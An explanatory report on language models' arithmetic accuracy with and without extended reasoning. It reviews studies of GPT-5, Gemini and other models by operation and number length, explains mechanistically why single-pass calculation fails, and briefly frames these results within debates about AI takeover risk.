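# Arithmetic With and Without Extended Reasoning, and What Uneven AI Capabilities Mean for Risk

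## Reasoning modes and the argument from simple mistakes

A large language model is a program that continues text, so it answers a question by producing a reply piece by piece. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that can either answer at once or first write out their working at length, which the user often never sees. Companies market the second mode as "reasoning" or "thinking", and accuracy in arithmetic depends heavily on it. The same product can get a sum wrong in the first mode and right in the second, and it can fail a school exercise even as its developer reports high scores in competition mathematics. People cite both kinds of result in disputes about how dangerous AI could become, particularly about takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over society's main decisions against the will of the people affected.

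### The case of 5.9 = x + 5.11

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and promoted it as making its chatbot, ChatGPT, a PhD-level expert, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* (2025). The launch material included strong results on questions from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament, according to Sherwood News' *GPT-5 a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything that sucks at spelling*. The next day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* listed users' complaints, including a report that GPT-5 had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, which takes one subtraction (x = 5.90 − 5.11 = 0.79).

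Several models were called "GPT-5", and only one of them seems to have had this trouble. On OpenAI's developer forum, the user who opened the thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* found the error only in the chat model, which had no reasoning mode. Another user then asked four models the same question 50 times each. The chat model got it right 4 times. The main reasoning model, set to "minimal" effort, got it right 47 times, and two smaller and cheaper reasoning models, also at minimal effort, got it right every time. OpenAI had introduced the minimal setting for developers who wanted fast replies without much reasoning first, so very little reasoning was enough for this question.

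This is one forum user's test, and it compares different models, so the reasoning setting was not the only thing that varied. Other posts in the thread show how fragile the failure was. With the same words on a single line the chat model succeeded about 45% of the time, against about 10% when line breaks spread them over three. It got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong and 5.90 − 5.11 right. One user added an instruction to bring all numbers to the same number of decimal places, and the chat model then wrote out its working, turned 5.9 into 5.90 and arrived at 0.79. (The instruction was also a strong hint, so that trial can't tell us how much the written working did by itself.)

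The mistake may have resembled one that GPT-5 made on a similar equation, 10.9 = x + 10.11, whose solution is also 0.79. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5, used inside Microsoft's office software, answered −0.21 in one mode. That is exactly 1 too low, which is what a pupil would get by borrowing needlessly from the units column, as if 0.9 were smaller than 0.11. In another mode, GPT-5 wrote and ran a short Python program and returned 0.79. The author suspects that the two modes passed the question to different models, but this is a guess. In a further trial, GPT-5 first answered correctly. The author then switched the conversation to the older GPT-4o, which answered −0.21, and switched back to GPT-5, which then gave −0.21 too. This was a single conversation, but it suggests that earlier text in a chat can cause a model to get a question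 wrong that it would otherwise get right.

OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on why models fail at addition, cites the forum thread among its examples. Similar cases continued to appear. In February 2026 a writer on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the free version of ChatGPT had missed some of the seven solutions to an easy problem. As one possible explanation, the writer guessed that the successes reported from mathematics competitions came from a specially trained AI and not from the free ChatGPT.

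### Four ways to produce an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be a word, part of a word, or a group of one to three digits. Bie and colleagues explain that GPT-5 splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left and leaves any remainder as a shorter token, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. In 5.9 and 5.11, the digits after the point are the single tokens 9 and 11. This may contribute to the confusion, though nothing in the forum thread proves it.

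The model makes one forward pass for each token it produces. In each pass, the text so far goes once through the model's layers, a fixed series of calculations, to give a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. A model that has to begin its reply with the answer must therefore do the whole calculation in the passes that produce the answer's digits, but if it can write something first, it can put intermediate results into the text and use them in later passes.

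Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a journalist's account of the first reasoning models, uses the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5 as an example. This exact string is unlikely to appear in a model's training text, so the model has no ready answer to repeat. When asked to go step by step, it writes 2+5=7, then 7+4=11, then 11+5=16, and so on to 6, and each of these small sums is familiar. This report calls such working in an ordinary reply "written steps".

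Extended reasoning takes the same idea further through training. Errors pile up over long working. If a model has a 2% chance of error at each of 50 steps, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. Ordinary training rewards a model for reproducing its example texts token by token, so when the example reads "2+2=4", it penalises "two and two make four" as heavily as "2+2=5". For its first reasoning models, OpenAI added reinforcement learning, which scores a whole attempt by whether the final answer is right. This method suited mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. Models trained this way write a much longer working text before they reply, and OpenAI hides most of it from users.

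With tool use, the model does not have to do the sum itself. It writes a request, such as a line of Python, other software runs it, and the result goes back into the text. This removes most arithmetic mistakes, but the model still has to call the tool and copy the result correctly, and Bie and colleagues saw a Google model with code execution fail at each of these. A reasoning mode also does not guarantee that the model will use the tool. In *GPT-5 still needs a second nudge for calculation?*, chandlertsien (2025), a user of the forum Hacker News, described asking GPT-5 for 356181.267 × (12 + 572) / 2 − 6752. The first reply used the reasoning mode and was wrong. When told to use a calculator, GPT-5 ran Python and got it right. This is one person's anecdote, but it illustrates the difference between extended reasoning and tool use.

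| Setting | What the model writes before the answer | Where the calculation happens |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Nothing | In the few forward passes that produce the answer itself |
| Written steps, reasoning mode off | Some working in the visible reply | Across many passes, which can reuse the steps already on the page |
| Extended reasoning | A long working text, usually hidden or summarised | Across many more passes, in a model trained to work this way |
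| Tool use | A request to a calculator or a program | In outside software |

People often confuse the first two rows. Turning the reasoning mode off removes the long working text, but the model can still set out a sum line by line in its reply, and many models do so unprompted when a problem looks hard. To get an immediate answer, a tester has to forbid those steps as well. Bie and colleagues ended their prompts with "Write just the answer", which keeps the steps out of the visible reply. That instruction does not switch off hidden reasoning in a model that has it, and they do not state which reasoning setting their models ran with. A claim that some model "can't add" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reasoning setting and its token budget, the tools, the prompt and the surrounding software.

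### How the modes reached products

Step-by-step prompting became widely known through a 2022 paper. Reasoning models became products in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The journalist at Understanding AI found that o1-preview solved every text puzzle he had used on earlier models, including whether 9.9 is more than 9.11. GPT-5's chat model failed a similar question eleven months later. He also wrote stories in which people move marbles between jars, and asked how many marbles each jar held at the end. GPT-4o could follow about 50 moves but lost track by 70, while the o1 models could follow up to 200 but made many mistakes at 250. The o1 models took longer to reply, sometimes a minute or more.

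At that stage, users who wanted extended reasoning had to choose a different model. From early 2025, developers also offered single models with a reasoning mode that users could switch on or off. OpenAI then designed GPT-5 to make this choice automatically. In ChatGPT, it combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sent each question to one of them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router learned from signals such as which answers people preferred and when they switched models manually.

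GPT-5's router failed at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Many of the complaints that VentureBeat gathered were about questions that seemed to go to the non-reasoning model by default. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), pointed out that a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the router had picked the wrong model. The possible answers differed greatly in quality. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) relayed business-school professor Ethan Mollick's observation that GPT-5 came first in the firm Artificial Analysis's rankings at high effort, but came below GPT-4.1, an older model with no reasoning mode, at minimal effort.

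OpenAI has since returned this choice to users in stages. GPT-5.1, in November 2025, had a fast version that could decide when to reason, though the router also remained, as Willison noted at the time. During the GPT-5.2 period, free users lost the router and received the fast model unless they asked for reasoning, according to Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give 14 September 2026 as the end of automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes.

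In late 2026, paying ChatGPT users set the amount of reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, though not every plan includes them all. Free users get a small, fast model called Luna by default and can press a "Think" button for harder questions. Business customers can still have ChatGPT add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected. Answering and reasoning have also become slightly less separate, since GPT-6 can start its reply while still reasoning and then add to it.

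These defaults matter because so many people encounter them. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that a billion people use the chatbot each week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, users largely ignored the earlier model switcher. If they treat the new controls the same way, most people who type a sum into the free version will see what the fast setting produces. The public's picture of what these systems can do therefore probably comes mostly from their weaker configurations.

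### Two arguments

One could argue from cases like 5.9 = x + 5.11 that if an AI system cannot do basic arithmetic unless its reasoning mode is on, the idea that it could take over the world is absurd.

The argument is appealing because it fits how skills develop in people, who, as Bie and colleagues observe, need arithmetic as a foundation for advanced mathematics. Someone who can't subtract decimals won't be able to prove theorems, and we would hardly expect that person to outmanoeuvre governments. Anyone who assumes that language models develop skills in the same order will take a failed subtraction as evidence about all of a model's more advanced abilities.

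The opposite argument is that if an AI system has produced a result few human experts could match, it must be close to having the power to threaten humanity.

An early version of this reasoning concerned the project that became o1. In November 2023, when OpenAI's work on models for difficult mathematics was still called Q*, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had written to its board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Understanding AI brought up the letter when o1 came out ten months later, and described the new models as extraordinary but not a threat to humanity.

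Each argument starts from performance on one kind of task, in one configuration, and ends with a claim about a very different task. Each also depends on an assumption about how abilities are related in a language model, which people tend to base on their experience of other people. The argument from failure also includes the factual claim that the model gets sums wrong with the reasoning mode off and right with it on, which can be measured.

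## Arithmetic with extended reasoning off and on

Extended reasoning improves arithmetic by an amount that depends on the operation and the length of the numbers. Without it, leading models of 2025 could compare long numbers well and add them fairly well, but got most long multiplications and divisions wrong. With it, the best of them got more than 90% of those multiplications and divisions right, though several others still missed a third or more. The models got most powers, roots and standard deviations wrong in both settings.

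### Nine tasks in two settings

Most of this evidence comes from *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, by Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026). Their paper proposes a new way to feed numbers into language models and begins by measuring how well existing models calculate. They tested eight models, five of them twice, once with as much reasoning as the settings allowed and once with reasoning off or at a minimum. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, ran only with reasoning, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick ran only without it.

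Three of the nine tasks involved comparing numbers. The model had to pick the largest or smallest number in a list, sort the list, or decide which of several intervals a number fell into. The other six were addition (including subtraction), multiplication, division, exponentiation (including roots), the mean of a list, and its standard deviation. Each model received 500 problems per task.

The numbers in the problems ranged from tiny fractions to just under 10¹⁵ and had up to 15 significant digits (the digits left after dropping zeros at either end). In addition and multiplication, the combined length of the two numbers varied evenly from 2 to around 30 significant digits, so most of the problems were longer than anything a person would try without paper.

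The instructions told the models to return only the answer in a fixed format, show no steps and use no tools. With reasoning off, most models answered almost immediately, averaging between 10 and 25 tokens per multiplication, which is little more than the answer itself. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used about 100 of the 128 reasoning tokens it was allowed, and Kimi K2, which averaged 78 tokens, so some of its replies may have contained working despite the instructions.

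Kreitner and colleagues scored the six calculation tasks in two ways. The first is exact match: the answer must be right to 15 significant digits. The second, which they call log-sMAPE, gives partial credit for being close. For a true value y and an answer ŷ, it starts from the relative error

|ŷ − y| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

and then takes the base-10 logarithm, divides it by −15 and caps the result at 1. (A tiny added constant keeps the logarithm defined when the error is zero.) The score is roughly the share of 15 digits that the model got right before its first mistake. Suppose the true answer is 123,456 and the model gives 123,999. The relative error is 543 / 247,455, or about 0.0022, and its logarithm is about −2.66. The score is 0.18, for an answer with three correct digits.

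On this measure, no model without extended reasoning passed 60% on multiplication, division, exponentiation or standard deviation. The best result in any of the four was 51.3%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro on division. The exact-match figures for the five models that ran in both settings show how much reasoning changed:

| Model | Addition, off → on | Multiplication, off → on | Division, off → on | Tokens per multiplication, off → on |
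|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% → 98.4% | 14.2% → 97.8% | 6.6% → 91.4% | 21 → 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% → 92.4% | 20.2% → 63.6% | 16.4% → 54.0% | 12 → 6,921 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% → 92.0% | 18.2% → 64.2% | 15.6% → 47.0% | 22 → 5,789 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% → 91.0% | 20.6% → 42.2% | 21.8% → 48.0% | 101 → 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% → 84.0% | 13.6% → 27.8% | 17.4% → 31.6% | 22 → 13,698 |

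("Off" means minimal reasoning for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

GPT-5 gained the most from extended reasoning. Its multiplication was among the worst of the five models at minimal effort and by far the best at high effort. Ranking the models by their immediate answers would therefore have been a poor guide to what they could do with extended reasoning.

Kreitner and colleagues describe addition as excellent in models both with and without extended reasoning. The log-sMAPE scores support this, at 79% to nearly 100% without extended reasoning and at least 96% with it. The exact-match results are less impressive, since GPT-5 at minimal effort got nearly a quarter of its additions wrong. Kreitner and colleagues also describe performance on means as excellent in both groups, but this is harder to accept because models without extended reasoning scored only 58% to 82% by log-sMAPE, compared with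 92% to 96% for models with it.

We can also roughly estimate how close the wrong answers were from the two scores together, because an exact answer scores 1 and the rest of the average score must come from wrong answers. When GPT-5 at minimal effort got an addition wrong, about the first 11 of 15 digits were still right on average, so the wrong sums were mostly near misses. When it got a multiplication wrong, only about the first three digits were right, so the wrong products were more like rough estimates.

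Comparing numbers was much easier. Without extended reasoning, every model scored at least 95% on both the sorting and the largest-or-smallest problems. Scores varied more on the interval task, where Llama 4 Maverick scored 76% and DeepSeek v3.1 scored 81%. With extended reasoning, every model scored at least 99% on all three tasks.

Extended reasoning made models more accurate on powers, roots and standard deviations, but still not reliable. GPT-5's exact-match score rose from 2.4% to 46.8% on exponentiation and from 3.8% to 34.4% on standard deviation. No other model scored above 14% on either.

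### What the reasoning costs

Kreitner and colleagues report that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation on the difficult tasks. GPT-5, for example, averaged 8,749 tokens for a multiplication, 16,165 for a division and 28,086 for a power or root. Using this many tokens per calculation would quickly become impractical in a task that needed hundreds of calculations.

The range doesn't fit every model, though. GPT OSS 120B got 87.2% of its multiplications exactly right with an average of 1,820 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more than seven times as much and got 27.8% right. More working helped each model, but the amount of working is a poor guide to which of two models will be more accurate.

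Proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 may also have used hidden tools while reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, and the visible reasoning looked like calculation by hand. They still could not rule out hidden tool use, so they treat the proprietary models' results as an upper bound. Hidden tools are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the open models DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3 also improved greatly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would not have got most of its products wrong if it had used a calculator.

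Language models can do better at arithmetic in a few tokens than these low scores without reasoning suggest. Kreitner and colleagues trained very small models, with 117 million parameters, on large numbers of arithmetic problems. With the standard way of splitting numbers into tokens, such a model got 29.0% of its multiplications right. With their own encoding, which turns each number into a single token built from its binary form, it got 97.8% without any written working, the same score as GPT-5 at high effort. The comparison with a general-purpose model is not an even one, because the small model was trained at length on these exact kinds of problem. Its scores on powers and standard deviations also remained poor, even when it was trained on one of those tasks alone. Still, the result suggests that the weakness of immediate answers has a lot to do with how today's models represent numbers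 and what they are trained on.

### How accuracy falls with length

Arithmetic load is the most useful measure for judging whether to trust a model with a particular multiplication, such as 347 × 468. An average over numbers of 1 to 15 digits is too broad for this. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) uses the load as a simple way to predict which multiplications a model will get wrong. It is the total number of digits in both numbers multiplied by the number of those digits that are not zero.

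The product 47 × 36 has four digits, all non-zero, so its load is 4 × 4 = 16. For 347 × 468, the load is 6 × 6 = 36. The product 300 × 400 also has six digits, but only two are non-zero, so its load is 6 × 2 = 12. This matches long multiplication on paper, where a zero saves a row or a step. The load is only a stand-in for the number of steps, since it ignores carrying and any shortcuts.

Balter and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as load increased because small errors accumulate over a long calculation, just as they do over long written working. They fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results to estimate the probability of a correct answer at any load. For most models, load alone explained about half or more of the variation in whether an answer was right, nearly as much as more complicated counts that include intermediate steps. For the larger of two Qwen models, it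 explained a little over a third.

The curves are steep. For typed numbers, the one for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5, gives these probabilities when neither number contains a zero:

| Multiplication | Load | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 digits × 3 digits | 36 | 99% | 91% |
| 4 digits × 4 digits | 64 | 68% | 18% |
| 5 digits × 5 digits | 100 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

GPT-5.4 almost always multiplies three-digit numbers correctly, but it is almost always wrong when each number has just two more digits. A user who tried a few products would therefore conclude that it can multiply or that it can't, depending on the length of the numbers. The percentages come from a fitted curve and are less certain than direct counts.

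Balter and colleagues do not state which reasoning settings they used. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, and GPT-5.4's results look more like those of a model using little or no reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, made no mistakes at any load up to 100, and its accuracy began to drop only at a load of around 360, as in 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also took over an hour for each set of problems, while other models took minutes, and it wrote at least ten times as much text. These differences suggest that it used extended reasoning.

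The same problems also appeared as number words, as pictures and, for some models, as audio. The main difficulty was the calculation rather than the format. In a separate check, models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at almost the same load with typed numbers as its audio version's did with spoken ones. Some models still had trouble with particular formats. Grok 4.20's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of 70 with typed digits but at 51 with pictures of number words.

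*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online test, seems to show that the newest models have overcome this problem. It has seven multiplication questions, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, each given five times. In May 2025 no model solved the longest one. After an update in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

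The test gives no reasoning or tool settings for these runs. The perfect scores could have come from immediate answers, thousands of tokens of hidden working, or a calculator, and only immediate answers would show that the newest models no longer need to reason. In the earlier run, at least some models showed their working. For example, o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make the multiplication easier.

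The improvement since 2025 may also be smaller than it looks. In the first run, the test's software rounded the answer key for the longest product, which has 18 digits, so it may have marked an exactly right reply as wrong. The update fixed this but did not rerun the older models.

*Emotion Prompts Don’t Help. Reasoning Does* compared several ways of asking mid-2025 models to multiply, including asking them to reason. For numbers of one to three digits, asking for reasoning was no better than an ordinary request. For four to seven digits it raised accuracy by 17 to 20 percent, and for eight to ten digits accuracy was close to zero with every prompt. With only ten cases per prompt and model, the figures for individual models mean little, but the overall pattern is plausible. Written steps help most in the middle range, where the calculation is too long for an immediate answer but short enough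 to finish without a mistake.

### Word problems answered at once

A more ordinary test than multiplying two 15-digit numbers is a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from an American middle-school contest and about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests. These are word problems with a lot of arithmetic, so the model has to work out what to calculate as well as do the calculation. The problems came from fairly obscure sources because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised many well-known ones. It could immediately give the correct answers to 80% to 90% of those, and its success was unrelated to how hard they were.

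Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of the 907 less familiar problems right when it had to answer immediately. The prompt included ten solved examples and started the model's reply with "Answer:", which left no room for working. When allowed up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, the model got 90.6% right. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which is probably less than 98% accurate.

In a setting between these two, the model still answered immediately, but the question was followed by irrelevant filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Surprisingly, the score rose to about 51%. Repeating the question several times or adding 300 words of meaningless Latin had the same effect. A difference this large on the same problems is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). The prompt described the filler as extra space to process the problem, but changing this description made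 almost no difference, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from encouragement in the wording.

The extra text gives the model more room to calculate, even though it contains no working, and it added about 6 percentage points. Reasoning added about 45, so most of its benefit probably comes from what the model writes and not simply from having more text to process.

Immediate answers are also improving, but slowly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in the time a person needs to do it, at which a model that can't write out any reasoning succeeds half the time. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) For GPT-5.5, the best model in this comparison, that length was about three minutes. The length has doubled roughly every 373 days, although the data fit anything from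 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it would reach about seven minutes by 2028. The tasks go well beyond arithmetic, so these times can't be converted into a number of digits, but the trend suggests that immediate answers will get steadily better at things that now need a reasoning mode.

### When one attempt is not enough

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so asking again can produce a different answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested how much repeated attempts help eight open reasoning models. The problems were addition and multiplication of numbers with one to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7. Base 7 uses only the digits 0 to 6, so 5 + 6 is written as 14 (one seven and four ones). Each model made 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length. The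 prompts always asked for step-by-step work, so the experiment shows how extended reasoning varies but has no comparison without it.

In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once, at every length. Multiplication in base 7 was the hardest combination. On average, 40% of its problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. The rules are the same as in base 10 apart from when to carry, and the prompt explained them. A reasoning mode evidently doesn't let these models apply a known procedure equally well in any number system. (Familiarity is the obvious explanation, since the models will have seen far more base-10 arithmetic in training.)

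Accuracy could drop abruptly as numbers got longer. One medium-sized model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, left 6% of base-7 multiplications unsolved with three-digit numbers and 74% with four-digit numbers.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model's first attempt can be misleading. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model got only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first try, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 tries. That is close to the 93% expected if each try had an independent 8% chance of success. But the same model never produced a right answer on base-7 multiplications of seven or more digits. A low score can therefore mean that a model can do a task but does it unreliably, or that it can't do the task at all within a realistic number of attempts.

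The 98% figure overstates how often a user would get the right answer, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 answers is correct, and the user would still have to know which one. Each attempt also had a limit of 10,240 tokens. Attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for base-10 addition, so some of the multiplication attempts may have reached the limit before they finished.

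### When reasoning makes things worse

On simple problems, a model trained for extended reasoning can do worse than a similar model without that training. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic task, including sums, products, sorting, medians and counting even numbers. The numbers were integers between −1,000 and 1,000, though many tasks used lists of up to 64.

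Microsoft's Phi-4 got 78.9% of these problems right and wrote about 379 tokens per answer. Two versions trained further for reasoning got 72.2% and 69.5%, and wrote 6,066 and 6,781 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues attribute such losses to overthinking, in which long working adds nothing useful and gives the model more chances to contradict itself. Some of the loss may also come from formatting errors, since the weaker of the two reasoning versions followed instructions for formatting the answer only 88.9% of the time, against 97.5% for the original.

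This doesn't conflict with Kreitner and colleagues' large gains. Phi-4 was free to write out its steps, and 379 tokens is enough for many of them, so the comparison is between written steps and extended reasoning. Phi-4 might have done much worse if it had answered immediately. The loss also isn't general even within the Phi-4 family, since the smaller Phi-4-mini rose from 54.6% to 70.2% with its reasoning version. The paper's headline figure, that reasoning models write about 18 times as much, matches the single pair of Phi-4 and its wordiest version.

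Raising reasoning effort from low to medium to high did not improve results on these tasks for GPT-5 or OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. A small amount of reasoning was apparently enough for short numbers, as it was for GPT-5 on 5.9 = x + 5.11.

Too small a limit can reduce accuracy, however. When Srivastava and colleagues cut reasoning models off at 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 72% to 44%. Qwen3 models normally wrote around 3,000 tokens on these tasks, so many of the shortened replies had probably not reached an answer. A reasoning mode with too few tokens can therefore score below an ordinary model that answers in a few lines.

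Reasoning can occasionally hurt performance on the harder test too. With full reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.0% of additions exactly right, up from 82.2% with minimal reasoning, but its log-sMAPE score fell slightly, from 99.6% to 97.4%. It made fewer mistakes, but they must have been larger on average. In a Google study, Bie and colleagues examined the kinds of mistakes models make in long addition.

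### Results by operation, length and setting

The percentages below are shares of correct answers, and ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Most of the models are from 2025, so the differences between settings are more likely than the exact figures to hold for newer models.

| Calculation and length | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | Setting not stated | Evidence |
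|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing or sorting numbers of up to 15 digits | 76–100% | 99–100% | – | Kreitner and colleagues |
| Addition and subtraction, up to 15 digits | 50–82% | 84–98% | – | Kreitner and colleagues |
| Mean of two to five numbers, up to 15 digits | 33–56% | 63–74% | – | Kreitner and colleagues |
| Multiplication, up to 15 digits | 14–23% | 28–98% | – | Kreitner and colleagues |
| Division, up to 15 digits | 7–22% | 32–91% | – | Kreitner and colleagues |
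| Powers, roots and standard deviation, up to 15 digits | 2–4% | 6–47% | – | Kreitner and colleagues |
| Multiplication of two 3-, 4- or 5-digit numbers without zeros | – | – | GPT-5.4: about 99%, 68% and under 1% | Balter and colleagues, fitted curve |
| Seven products, from 2 × 2 digits to 9 × 9 digits | – | – | Three models of 2026: 100% | *LLM Mental Math*, informal |
| Base-10 addition, 1 to 10 digits | – | 100% solved at least once in 32 attempts | – | Liu and colleagues |
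| Base-7 multiplication, 1 to 10 digits | – | 60% solved at least once in 32 attempts, on average | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Basic tasks with integers up to 1,000 | Phi-4: 79%; Phi-4-mini: 55% (written steps allowed) | Phi-4: 70–72%; Phi-4-mini: 70% | – | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Easy competition word problems | 45%, or 51% with filler text | 91% | – | Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 problems |

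## Why single-pass calculation fails and written steps help

When a language model has to answer at once, it adds and multiplies using many partial rules, which together usually produce the right answer when the numbers are short. With long numbers, models tend to lose track of which digits belong in the same column and get carries wrong. Written steps help because the model can start each new pass from a result it has already written down. For four-digit multiplication, though, the limit seems to come mainly from training, since a model trained the right way can do the calculation in a single pass.

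### How a model adds in one pass

Most of the evidence on these rules comes from interpretability, a field that examines the calculations inside a model and alters them to see how the output changes. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron becomes active when its input fits a pattern, making some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that do arithmetic in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. That model has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it produces the whole answer to a problem like 226 − 68 in one pass. The researchers ran the model on one problem and replaced one component's output with its output from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, the component was important. About 200 neurons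 in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but together they can narrow it down. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only three (158, 168 and 178) end in 8. A few more rules of this kind would leave 158, the right answer.

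To test whether the rules produced the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not. Accuracy didn't collapse in either case, because other rules still contributed to the right answer.

The same study found that when the model got a problem wrong, the neurons whose rules applied gave the right answer less total support than when it got one right, even though there were slightly more of them. The method therefore works like a vote that usually, but not always, picks the right answer. The procedure children learn at school, by contrast, works for any numbers if they follow it correctly.

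To use a rule about even numbers or last digits, the model must represent numbers in a way that makes those properties easy to find. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises the research on this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add two numbers by combining their helices. A number's position along the spring corresponds to its size, while its position around the coil repeats at regular intervals, like that of a clock hand.

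The numbers 6, 16 and 36 all have the same position on a dial with ten marks. Adding turns on such a dial gives the last digit of 36 + 59. Six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths makes one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5. The hand would be in the same place for 85, 95 or 105, so the model also needs an estimate of the sum's size.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 using two paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low nineties and the last digit is 5, the only possible answer is 95.

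When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding in a single pass. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated an immediate answer.

These findings are fairly consistent with each other. Nikankin and colleagues regard the wave-like codes as one ingredient among many, and the two paths in Claude look like groups of rules for size and for remainders. But the findings all concern short numbers, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes even on short prompts. Larger models may have learned better methods for long numbers.

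Behavioral tests also suggest that models don't apply a general rule of addition. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping the two numbers changed the answer in up to 20% of cases, and that accuracy fell to 7.5% or less when symbols replaced digits. The symbol test is hard to interpret, because people would also struggle to add in an unfamiliar notation. The swapping test is stronger evidence, because anyone who followed the school method without slips would get the same answer in either order.

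Yan and colleagues also gave the models the rules of addition explicitly, and accuracy dropped by 29.49%. Asking for an explanation before the answer made little difference. Evidently, text written before an answer helps only if it contains intermediate results that the model can use, not just because it is about the right subject.

### Carrying from the wrong end

People add from right to left because carries move that way. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, and in an immediate answer it can't go back and change that digit.

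In 4,527 + 5,472, every column adds up to 9, so there are no carries and the answer is 9,999. Raising the last digit of the second number by one makes the units add up to 10, which sends a carry through every column and changes the answer to 10,000. Because a change in the last digit can alter every digit of the answer, a model must take account of every column before it can write the correct first digit.

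Few sums are this awkward, so a shortcut works most of the time. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models anticipate a carry by checking only the next column to the right. In 147 + 291, the tens add to 13, so the shortcut correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the hundreds digit of 438. In 147 + 255, the tens add to 9, so the shortcut predicts no carry and gives 3 for the hundreds. But the units add to 12, and their carry raises the tens to 10, so the answer is 402.

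When two numbers with random digits are added, the shortcut should get the carry wrong about 5% of the time, because one column in ten adds up to exactly 9 and about half of those columns receive a carry. When three numbers are added, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and one column in five adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, where the incoming carry can change the carry to the next column. This fits the finding in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models are good at adding two numbers but fail with more.

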